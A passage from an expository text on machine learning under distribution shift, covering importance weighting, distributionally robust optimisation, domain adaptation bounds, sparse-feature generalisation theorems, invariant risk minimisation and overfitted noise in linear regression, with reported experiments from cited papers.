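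Many different models can have zero training loss, so the weights might still influence which one training finds. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that they do not in linear regression with more coefficients than examples. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) The argument has three steps:

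1. Each step of gradient descent changes the coefficients by a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its weight and its current error.
2. The total change is therefore always some combination of the training inputs.
3. If no training input is a combination of the others, only one such change fits every label exactly. Training that reaches zero error must end there.

With a single example, input (1, 2) and label 5, gradient descent from zero can only reach coefficients that are multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that gives 5 is (1, 2) itself. Giving the example a larger weight makes the first steps longer, but training still converges to (1, 2), even if the weight varies during training. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that unweighted, weighted and worst-case training converged to the same coefficients.

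The result extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Adding a small penalty on the distance from the starting parameters does not help much. If the penalised network's training error still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted network by at most about √ε. The theory assumes very long training, and practical networks may not be wide enough for the linear approximation to be accurate.

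The argument is different for classifiers because the usual logistic loss never reaches zero. The parameters keep growing, and the boundary between the classes approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training points. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, which does not move this boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect.

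Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed that importance weights can lose their effect as a deep network trains. They trained a network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights and that number were no longer clearly related. Networks trained with different weights made the same predictions about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point. The weights still had little effect when the researchers deliberately mislabeled 5% of the training images, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

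The effect of the weights can take a long time to disappear. Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognise paraphrases, and its predictions settled only after more than 100 passes through the training data, while developers typically fine-tuned such models for three or four. Weights may therefore influence a briefly trained model even though they would not affect it after longer training.

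### Making weights matter again

One remedy is to keep the model from fitting every training example. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, and early stopping each restored some of the effect of the importance weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They object that the influence of the importance weights then depends on the strength of the penalty or the stopping time, and no principle connects these settings to the density ratio.

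Discarding data is cruder than weighting, but its effect lasts through long training because it changes which examples the model has to fit. To reproduce the camera's deployment mix, developers could keep all 200 night images and a random 800 of the 9,800 daytime ones. This leaves 1,000 images, far fewer than the effective sample size of 3,770 under weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images of one class clearly shifted their network's predictions towards the other, and that weighting the loss did not undo the shift.

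Changing the loss function is another option. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the logistic loss, which falls exponentially as an example moves farther onto the correct side of the boundary. If m is an example's margin, its loss is roughly e^(−m), and

10 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 2.3))

A weight of 10 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.3, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. If the loss instead falls as 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 10 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, however large it is. The boundary then depends on the weights even after the classifier has fitted every example.

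Wang and colleagues prove that this can affect accuracy. In their setting, one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, but the two are equally common in deployment. With severe imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong on at least one case in eight. The new loss can bring the error close to zero in high dimensions, but the proof weights the rarer class by about τ³ instead of the density ratio, τ. The larger weight balances the two classes' influence on the boundary during training.

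The experiments used neural networks trained on ten times as many cats as dogs and on a small set of celebrity portraits. With the same weights, the new loss consistently gave higher test accuracy than the logistic loss, by as much as 9%. Raising the weights to a higher power improved it further. The new loss was about as accurate as other losses designed for imbalanced data, although one of those did 2% better on cats and dogs after extensive tuning. Discarding data from the larger groups was also competitive.

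### Training for the worst case

All of these weights require knowledge of Q. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) needs only a set of distributions that might contain it. Training then looks for the model that minimises

max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of [risk on Q]

where D is a measure of distance and ρ is the largest shift the developers want to prepare for. In practice, the training sample takes the place of P, so each Q is a different weighting of the training examples. DRO is thus a form of reweighting in which the weights follow the model's current errors.

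With the chi-squared divergence as the distance, DRO amounts to penalising the variance of the loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument in the last section showed that the risk on Q can exceed the risk on P by at most √(ρ × variance of the loss). The worst distribution reaches this limit by making each case more or less common in proportion to its loss:

q/p = 1 + √(ρ / variance) × (loss − risk on P)

The squared difference between this ratio and 1 averages exactly ρ. If ρ is small enough that the ratio is never negative, minimising the worst-case loss is the same as minimising the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss.

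If ρ is a small constant divided by n, the penalty is about as large as the sampling error in the training loss. For the camera, with 10,000 images and ρ = 2.7/n, the penalty is about 0.2 percentage points. With ρ this small, DRO guards against overfitting because it avoids models whose low average loss may be due to chance. Protecting against a real distribution shift requires a much larger ρ.

The choice of what may shift can be as important as its size. Compare the original camera classifier with a hypothetical alternative that is worse by day and better at night, with ρ set to the camera's true value of 1.65:

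| | Day error | Night error | Risk on P | Worst case if only the day–night mix can change | Worst case if any image can become more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 30% | 1.58% | 6.8% | 17.6% |
| Alternative | 2% | 10% | 2.16% | 3.6% | 20.8% |

Ordinary training selects the original classifier. DRO selects the alternative if only the mix of day and night can change, because the penalty then applies to the difference between the day and night error rates. If the frequency of each image can change separately, the variance of the loss depends only on the overall error rate, so DRO ranks the classifiers in the same order as ordinary training. DRO then optimizes for the same unlikely worst case that made the chi-squared bound loose.

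### Experiments with known groups

Group DRO avoids this pessimism by allowing only the mix of known groups to change. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises the largest group loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) presents a practical algorithm for this. The algorithm gives each group a weight that rises exponentially with the group's current loss, then takes the next training step on the weighted loss. This adds less than 5% to the running time, but the developers must know which group each training example belongs to.

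Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three datasets in which a feature of the input usually predicts the label in training but need not do so in deployment:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA contains 162,770 training portraits, labelled by hair colour. Only 1,387 show blond men.
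- MultiNLI contains 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions, and only 1,521 pairs contain such a word although the first sentence implies the second.

The researchers fine-tuned standard image and language networks of the time, ResNet-50 and BERT. They measured accuracy on new examples from whichever group the model did worst on:

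| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard regularisation | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard regularisation | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

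With standard regularisation, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. It made hardly any difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it helped on Waterbirds. The models did badly on the rare groups because they had overfitted them.

With a strong penalty, the models could no longer fit every training example, so fitting some groups better meant fitting others worse. Ordinary training fit the rare groups poorly, and its training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7%. Group DRO's was 97.5%, and most of this accuracy carried over to new images. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was at most three percentage points below that of ordinary training. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

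The model still overfitted small groups more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant chosen by testing. This gives the smallest groups more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about three points.

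Much of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA did not depend on DRO. In a further comparison with more thorough tuning, the researchers sampled every group equally often, a form of fixed weighting. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO, with uncertainties of one to three points. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weights always reproduce the DRO solution for convex losses, but such weights may not exist for neural networks. Even when they exist, finding them is as hard as solving the DRO problem.

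These datasets suit group DRO unusually well, because the researchers knew in advance which feature was misleading and used it to define the groups. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on more realistic shifts, where in most cases neither weighting nor DRO significantly improved on ordinary training, even with early stopping. They recommend collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model. Later theoretical work on models that interpolate has often left out weighting. For instance, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* that weighting offers no advantage for such models, and they analyse unweighted methods instead.

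### Choosing a different training distribution

Developers who can choose their training inputs can sometimes get lower error by not matching the deployment distribution. Suppose the true relation is a straight line with noise of variance σ², and the deployment inputs are again spread evenly between 1 and 2. Training on n inputs from that distribution gives an expected squared error, beyond the noise, of about 2σ²/n. If the developers instead take a quarter of their measurements at x = 0 and the rest at x = 2, the error falls to about 1.11σ²/n, even though nearly all deployment inputs lie between these two values and are absent from training. The error is lower because widely separated points determine the slope more precisely.

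This works only because the model class contains the true relation. If the true relation is y = x², fitting a line to the same measurements gives y = 2x. Its squared error in deployment is 0.53, almost 100 times that of a line fitted to deployment inputs.

The gain in this example is less than a factor of two. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that the choice of training distribution can determine whether a task is learnable at all, even with the best efficient method for each distribution. The tasks are Boolean functions, which map n bits to one bit. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

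The construction starts with a family of functions, each determined by a secret key of n bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function easily. Without it, an efficient learner that has seen the outputs on some random inputs cannot predict the outputs on new ones much better than chance. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function on n special inputs so that its outputs there are the bits of the key.

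Suppose that n is 100 and deployment inputs are uniformly random. If the training inputs come only from the 100 special ones, the learner needs about 520 examples on average to see them all. It can then read off the key and compute the function everywhere. If the training inputs are uniformly random too, the chance that an example is one of the special inputs is about 8 in 10²⁹, so the learner will in practice never see one.

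The obstacle is computation. If the learner could search through all 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys, about 1,450 random examples would be enough for an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, by the formula for finite classes in the last section. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example depends on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural problems behave the same way.

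## Generalising when the two distributions barely overlap

Weighting cannot correct for deployment inputs that never occur in training. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such gaps are typical of high-dimensional problems. Yet models often do well on inputs that P could not have produced. For example, the roadside-camera classifier would probably do well after the time stamp's font changed.

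Aaronson and colleagues give an even simpler example. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training image but yellow in every deployment image. The training images fit two rules equally well, "cat" and "cat XOR yellow corner". (XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) The second rule gives the same answer as "cat" on every training image and the opposite answer on every deployment image. A network can represent either rule about equally easily, yet nobody expects it to fail in deployment.

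### A bound based on disagreement

One approach uses the distance of Ben-David and colleagues mentioned earlier, which depends on how often two models from the class disagree. Let Q(h ≠ h′) be the share of deployment inputs on which models h and h′ give different answers, and P(h ≠ h′) the share of training inputs. Then define

D = max over h, h′ in the class of | Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′) |

This is half of what they call the HΔH-divergence. As before, λ is the lowest sum of error rates on P and Q that any one model in the class achieves. Call that model h*. The bound for a trained model h takes three steps:

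1. If h is wrong on a deployment input, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The error of h on Q is therefore at most the error of h* on Q plus Q(h ≠ h*).
2. Both models belong to the class, so Q(h ≠ h*) is at most P(h ≠ h*) + D.
3. If the two models disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h*) is at most the error of h on P plus the error of h* on P.

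The two errors of h* add up to λ, which gives

risk on Q ≤ risk on P + D + λ

Steps 1 and 3 both use the triangle inequality, with the rate of disagreement as the distance between two models.

For the cats and dogs, suppose only the corner pixel changes. If the class contains both "cat" and "cat XOR yellow corner", λ is 0. But D is 1, because the two rules always agree in training and always disagree in deployment, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. If every model in the class ignores the corner pixel, D is 0 and the bound equals the risk on P.

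Adding models to a class never raises λ, which is a minimum over models, and never lowers D, which is a maximum over pairs of models. Redko and colleagues illustrate the effect on D with training and deployment points that are mixed together. Linear classifiers cannot separate the two groups, but more flexible ones separate them fairly well, so the measured distance is much larger for the flexible class. A large network is therefore likely to have a small λ and a large D. Aaronson and colleagues think that D is almost never small enough in the cases people care about.

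Training data can be informative even when λ is large. If every label were reversed in deployment, the training data would fully determine the right answers, but a model that fitted the training data would always be wrong in deployment.

### Why no method is guaranteed to succeed

The bound applies to any model in the class, including one chosen without looking at deployment inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can, in general, use unlabelled deployment data to avoid the terms D and λ. Under covariate shift, neither a small D nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success.

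Their construction for the first case uses points on a line. Suppose 1,000 training points, all with label 0, alternate with 1,000 deployment points, all with label 1. The models are thresholds, which give label 1 to everything left of a cut-off and label 0 to everything else. Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch between their cut-offs, and any stretch contains almost the same share of the training points as of the deployment points, so D is 0.001. Covariate shift also holds, since no point has two different labels. But a threshold that fits the training data must have its cut-off at the far left, so it is wrong on at least 99.9% of the deployment points.

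| Class of models | D | λ | Bound on the error in deployment after a perfect fit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.001 | 0.999 | 100% |
| Every possible labelling | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A different method would not help. Suppose a second world differs only in that the deployment points have label 0. The labelled training points and the unlabelled deployment points look identical in the two worlds, so a method must make the same predictions in both. Each prediction on a deployment point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the method's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or higher. This limit holds even though some threshold in each world labels every deployment point correctly, and collecting more data of either kind would not change it.

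The corner pixel example shows why a small λ is not enough either. The true labelling rule might be "cat" or "cat XOR yellow corner". In both cases covariate shift holds and λ is 0, but we cannot tell from the training images which rule is correct.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that these examples still work when P and Q overlap, because inputs missing from one distribution can be given a tiny probability there while leaving the samples practically unchanged. They also point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples. Almost any set of labels is then consistent with the covariate shift assumption.

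Importance weighting is a risky fallback. The paper describes pairs of tasks that a learner cannot distinguish using the training data. In each pair, weighting the examples to resemble the deployment inputs greatly improves the model on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

The impossibility results no longer apply once some labels from deployment are available. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises

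α × (error on deployment examples) + (1 − α) × (error on training examples)

for some α between 0 and 1. The best α according to their bound depends on the sample sizes, the VC dimension d, and D + λ. Once there are more than roughly d/(D + λ)² deployment examples, the best choice is to ignore the training examples altogether. If d is 100 and D + λ is 0.1, this happens at about 10,000 deployment examples. When they tested the idea on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate values of α did better than using only one dataset or weighting all examples equally.

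### Making the two distributions look alike

The bound also inspired a popular family of methods for making D small. The network converts each input into an internal representation, a list of numbers that its last layers use to make the prediction. These methods train the network to have a low error on P and to make the representations of training and deployment inputs look alike. They require no deployment labels.

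Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, showed with a counterexample that achieving both aims does not guarantee a low error on Q. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, discuss an example in which the inputs are points in a square:

| | Points with label 1 | Points with label 0 |
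|---|---|---|
| Training | Top left | Bottom right |
| Deployment | Top right | Bottom left |

The true rule is that points in the top half have label 1, but in training, being in the left half predicts the label just as well. Horizontal positions are spread evenly in both training and deployment, so a representation that keeps only the horizontal position makes the two distributions identical and allows zero training error. But the resulting model is wrong on every deployment point.

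Wu and colleagues explain this by splitting the risk on Q exactly into the risk on P, a term for the change in the relation between representation and label, and a term for the change in the frequencies of the representations. Making the representations look alike reduces the last term but does not address the change in relation, which causes all the errors here.

The method works in a variant of the example where all the deployment points lie on the vertical line through the middle of the square. Their horizontal position never varies, so a representation that keeps it no longer looks the same in training and deployment. Only the vertical position looks the same in both, and it gives the right answer. Wu and colleagues think this is why the method succeeds when the training images are from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the deployment images are the same kind of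 digits on coloured backgrounds. The two sets of images don't overlap, but the digit is the only useful signal they share.

### Models that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues take a different approach, in which P and Q can differ completely on features that play no role in the labels or the predictions. Suppose each input has n features, and that both the true rule f and the learned model h use at most k of them. Such rules are called k-sparse. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules allowed on any given set of k features. Their theorem requires at least

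C · (d + k log n) / ε · log( 1 / (δε) )

independent training examples, for a certain constant C. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse model that fits all the examples then has an error rate of at most ε on every Q that meets one condition. The features used by h or f, taken together, must have the same joint distribution in Q as in P.

The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, and there are at most 2k of these. If those features have the same joint distribution in P and Q, the two rules disagree equally often in both. The classical theorem for i.i.d. data guarantees that they rarely disagree on P, so they rarely disagree on Q as well.

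An approximate match is also enough. We need to calculate the ε-weight ratio introduced earlier only for the features that h or f uses. If this ratio is r, rε replaces ε in the formula. When the time stamp's font changes, the ratio is 0 for whole images but 1 for the features used by a classifier and a true rule that both ignore the time stamp.

The term k log n is the price of not knowing in advance which features matter. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose k features out of n, and taking the logarithm gives k log n. As an example, suppose that all features are yes-or-no answers and the true rule uses three of them. There are 256 possible rules for three such answers. By the formula for finite classes, an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence requires:

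| What the learner knows | Examples required |
|---|---|
| Which three features matter | 171 |
| Three out of 1,000 features matter | 549 |
| Three out of 1,000,000 features matter | 964 |

A thousand times as many candidate features therefore requires less than twice as many examples.

It would not be enough for P and Q to match only on the features that the true rule uses. Suppose the true rule is x₁, and another feature x₂ is always 0 in training. The model x₁ XOR x₂ fits every training example, but if x₂ is always 1 in deployment, the model is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ is unchanged. The theorem excludes the XOR model when k = 1. When k = 2 it allows the model, and the guarantee then covers only deployments in which x₂ is still always 0.

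Matching each feature separately is not enough either. In the square example, "top half" and "left half" each depend on one coordinate, and each coordinate has the same distribution in training and deployment. The theorem still gives no guarantee for "left half", because the coordinates are combined differently in deployment.

Developers can check the part of the condition that concerns their model, because they know which features it uses and can compare those features in unlabelled data from P and Q. They can't do the same for the true rule f. If the label depended on the corner pixel, a model that ignored the pixel would fail, and developers couldn't detect the problem from the training images. The theorem therefore states the intuition that the corner pixel doesn't matter as an explicit assumption about f.

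### An experiment on incomes

Aaronson and colleagues tested whether sparser models perform better under a real distribution shift, using 2024 survey data from the US Census Bureau. They trained models on 81,451 people in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. After they converted categories such as occupation into separate yes-or-no columns, the data had 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the standard set of features for this task.

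The models were logistic regressions, which predict from a weighted sum of the columns, with an L1 penalty on the size of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty gives a model that uses fewer columns. The researchers tried 17 strengths, with five random splits of the Californian data for each. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on people above and below the income threshold:

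| Average number of columns used | Balanced accuracy, held-out Californians | Balanced accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns. Models with more columns also used ones whose frequencies differed more between the two states. Testing on held-out Californians hardly revealed the problem, since the model with 702 columns did as well on them as the model with 102.

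The result fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it. Developers who chose the penalty by accuracy on held-out Californians would have ended up with about 449 columns and lost only 0.6 points in Texas. The large drop came only when there was almost no penalty. Some of that drop may be due to how the researchers prepared the data. They set the columns for categories found only in California to zero for every Texan, so a model with a large weight on such a column would lose that information. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not check the theorem's condition, since they compared columns one at a time and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

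### Who chooses the features

The corner pixel is a modern version of a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on, while "bleen" means blue until that date and green from then on. Every emerald anyone has examined so far has been both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect emeralds to be green in 2031 rather than blue.

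If the features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire, a preference for fewer features (sparsity) selects "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" over "Emeralds are grue and sapphires are bleen". The first depends only on the kind of stone, while the second also depends on the time.

Goodman anticipated this kind of answer. He imagined people for whom grue and bleen are the basic concepts, and who could define green only as "grue until 2030 and bleen from then on". The same objection applies to features. If we replace the kind of stone with a feature that equals it before 2030 and is its opposite afterwards, the grue rule uses only this new feature, while the green rule needs the time too. The theorem holds for either set of features, but a preference for sparse rules leads to opposite predictions under the two sets. Aaronson and colleagues therefore assume that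 experience comes already divided into distinguished features, such as sight and sound. That seems reasonable for the columns of a census table, but less clearly so for photographs, where no single pixel or small set of pixels corresponds to "cat".

They remove part of this dependence on the choice of features. The first layer of a network usually replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, so a rule that used three of the original features may depend on every new coordinate. Their more general theorem covers models that depend on at most k weighted sums of the features, whatever the weights. P and Q must match on the subspace spanned by the sums that h and f use, but can differ in any way in the remaining directions.

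This flexibility requires more data. The bound on the number of examples now grows in proportion to n instead of log n. In general this is unavoidable, because even rules based on the sign of a single weighted sum have VC dimension n. The rule applied to the sums also has to be fairly simple. A function that alternates between 0 and 1 on successive unit intervals, applied to weighted sums in every possible direction, gives a class with infinite VC dimension, like the sine waves described earlier. Networks of a fixed size with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, have finite VC dimension.

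Goodman's objection still applies after the generalisation, because the change from green to grue reverses a feature after a certain date, and no weighted sum of the time and the kind of stone can do that.

It is also unclear how far the theorem explains why trained networks succeed. It covers every sparse model that fits the data, but does not show that training finds one. Aaronson and colleagues leave algorithms for finding the relevant subspace as an open problem. A preference for sparse rules can also be harmful. In the Waterbirds data from the last section, a rule based on whether the background is blue might well use fewer features than one that recognises the bird.

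### Features that stay reliable across environments

Training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, might help developers identify which features will remain reliable, even if data from a single distribution cannot. If developers know which environment each example comes from, they can check whether a feature's relation to the label varies between environments. A feature whose relation to the label varies between hospitals is unlikely to be reliable at a new one.

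Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds on this idea. It looks for a representation on which the same final predictor is the best possible one in every training environment. Their standard test, Coloured MNIST, consists of handwritten digits in two colours. The label depends on the digit's shape, but its designers reversed 25% of the labels at random, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label better than shape in training but is nearly always misleading in deployment:

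| Rule | Accuracy, first training environment | Accuracy, second training environment | Accuracy, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training favours colour because it pools the two environments, and colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled data. IRM should avoid relying on colour, because the best predictor based on colour would be 90% confident in one environment and 80% in the other, while the best predictor based on shape is 75% confident in both.

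Wu and colleagues point out that IRM checks for a stable relation between representation and label, but ignores changes in how often each representation occurs. If deployment produces representations that were rare or absent in training, the predictor may do badly on them, and their experiments confirmed that this can reduce accuracy. Methods that make representations look alike have the opposite weakness. A relation that is the same in two or three environments may also change in the next one.

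In practice, IRM and similar methods have been disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many of them in 2020 with DomainBed, a common set of datasets and procedures, and found that none consistently beat carefully implemented ordinary training. They attributed much of this to model selection. Each method has settings to tune, and developers normally have no deployment labels to tune them with. On Coloured MNIST, tuning on held-out images from the training environments would favour a model that relies on colour, which is 85% accurate there, over one that relies on shape, which is 75% accurate. The result may also reflect the choice of datasets, since these methods have little to correct in a benchmark without misleading features.

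Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, offer another explanation. They argue that ordinary training learns stable relations by itself if the training environments differ enough. To test this, they compared the original Coloured MNIST with a version in which colour was right only 50% of the time in the second training environment:

| Training method | Accuracy in deployment, original data | Accuracy in deployment, more varied data |
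|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

With the more varied data, ordinary training did much better in deployment, and IRM did better still. IRM did worse than ordinary training on the original data, which the test's designers had built to show the need for methods like IRM. Zheng and Teng also swapped the colours of the test images. For images from the first training environment, this lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network by 55 points with the original data and by 33 points with the more varied data, so the network still relied heavily on colour even when trained on the more varied data.

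Ordinary training probably did not benefit from the differences between environments, however, because it does not use information about which environment an image comes from. If colour is right 90% of the time in half the images and 50% of the time in the other half, the pooled data are the same as data from one environment where colour is right 70% of the time. When colour and shape point to different labels in the original data, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the best model follows colour. In the more varied data, shape is right in about 56% of such conflicts, so the best model follows shape. The best model switches to shape when the average accuracy of colour falls below 75%, the accuracy of shape. The networks may have continued to use colour because they had trouble learning from shape, as the greyscale result suggests.

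Zheng and Teng's regression example shows the same thing. A stable feature z₁ helps to determine the label y, and a misleading feature z₂ is a noisy copy of the label:

y = γz₁ + noise with variance b

z₂ = y + noise with variance c

Given enough data, ordinary least squares predicts

[c / (b + c)] · γz₁ + [b / (b + c)] · z₂

Suppose b = 1 and c equals 1, 2 and 3 in three equally large environments. The average of c is then 2, and z₂ gets a weight of 1/3. With thirty environments, in which c runs from 1 to 30, the average is 15.5 and the weight falls to about 0.06. A single environment with c = 15.5 would give the same weight.

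The paper's theoretical support is weak. It proposes that ordinary least squares finds the stable relation whenever the causal relation is linear and unaffected by the environment. This is false when the inputs include effects of the label, because least squares gives z₂ a positive weight in the paper's own example. Two theorems also state that a larger shift lowers an upper limit on the share of environments in which the model's error is at least a tolerance ε. Both are false as stated because they allow ε to be 0. Error is never negative, so the share is then always 100%, while the supposed limit can be far lower.

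For developers who use ordinary training, the useful environments are therefore those where the misleading feature often fails. If colour is right 95% of the time in one environment and 75% in another, the two differ more than the original pair, but the average is still 85%, so ordinary training would rely on colour just as much. IRM could benefit from the larger difference because it compares the environments instead of pooling them.

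## When fitted noise becomes harmful after a shift

Overfitting is benign only if the part of the model that fits the noise barely affects predictions on typical inputs. A shift can change which inputs are typical, so overfitting that looked benign on held-out data can cause large errors in deployment.

### How linear regression stores noise

Linear regression with more coefficients than examples is the clearest case. Suppose the inputs vary a lot in a few major directions (weighted sums of the features) and only slightly in each of many minor ones. In photographs, for example, overall brightness might be a major direction, while grain from the camera sensor is spread over thousands of minor ones. The label depends only on the major directions and on noise with variance σ².

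With 100 examples and 5 major directions, the major coefficients alone cannot fit all the noise, so the minimum-norm solution also uses the minor ones. If there are 10,000 minor directions with equal variance, this does little harm on P:

1. In 10,000 dimensions, the minor parts of two inputs are nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√10,000, or 0.01.
2. The solution can therefore fit the noise in one label by adjusting the coefficients along that example's own minor part, which hardly changes the predictions for other inputs.
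3. For a new input from P, the noise in each training label moves the prediction by about 1% of its size. These 100 small errors have random signs, so together they come to about √100 × 0.01σ = 0.1σ, which adds 0.01σ² to the squared error.

If a noisier sensor multiplies the variance in the minor directions by 100, the minor part of each input becomes ten times as long, so the same coefficients move the predictions by about σ instead of 0.1σ. The added squared error rises from 0.01σ² to σ². Held-out data from P would not reveal this risk, because the model fitted the noise in directions where those inputs hardly vary.

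Tang and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. Let vⱼ be the variance of the training inputs in direction j and uⱼ the variance of the deployment inputs in the same direction. The k directions with the largest vⱼ are the major ones. The effective number of minor directions is

R_k = (Σ vⱼ)² / Σ vⱼ², with both sums over the minor directions

This equals the actual number of minor directions if they all have the same variance, and is smaller if a few of them dominate. Without a shift, an earlier result by Tsigler and Bartlett limits the variance of the predictions to a constant times

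σ² (k/n + n/R_k)

The first term is the usual cost of estimating k coefficients from n examples, and the second comes from the noise stored in the minor directions. Under covariate shift, the limit becomes a constant times

σ² (A · k/n + B · n/R_k)

Here A is the average of uⱼ/vⱼ over the major directions. B is Σ vⱼuⱼ / Σ vⱼ² over the minor directions, which is an average of the same ratio that gives more weight to directions with a larger vⱼ. Both equal 1 when there is no shift. With five major directions, and leaving out the constant, the bound is:

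| Examples (n) | Equal minor directions (R_k) | No shift | Minor variances 100 times as large in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.06σ² | 1.05σ² |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.05σ² | 4.01σ² |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.05σ² | 0.15σ² |

Increasing the training set from 100 to 400 examples slightly improves the bound on P but makes the bound after the shift almost four times worse, because the model has to fit the noise in 300 more labels. Using ten times as many minor directions spreads the noise more thinly and removes most of the harm caused by the shift.

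A shift can also reduce the effect of fitted noise on predictions. This happens when deployment inputs vary less than training inputs in the minor directions, which makes B less than 1. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls such shifts beneficial and the opposite kind malignant.

The bias is less sensitive to the shift in this example. The total variance of the minor directions acts like a ridge penalty (a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients) and shrinks the major coefficients. If each major direction has variance 1 and each minor direction has variance 0.001, the total minor variance is 10, and the solution recovers about 100/110, or 91%, of each major coefficient. The 100-fold shift only about doubles Tang and colleagues' upper bound on the squared bias.

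In simulations of interpolating models with n² minor directions, the error fell roughly as 1/n even when variances were up to 100 times as large in deployment as in training, although larger shifts gave larger errors. The harm from a shift of fixed size therefore vanishes as n grows, if the number of minor directions grows fast enough.

### Regression on the major directions only

Principal component regression avoids fitting noise in the minor directions. It finds the k directions in which the training inputs vary most and fits the labels using only those. The coefficients in all other directions are zero, so extra variation there has almost no effect on the predictions.

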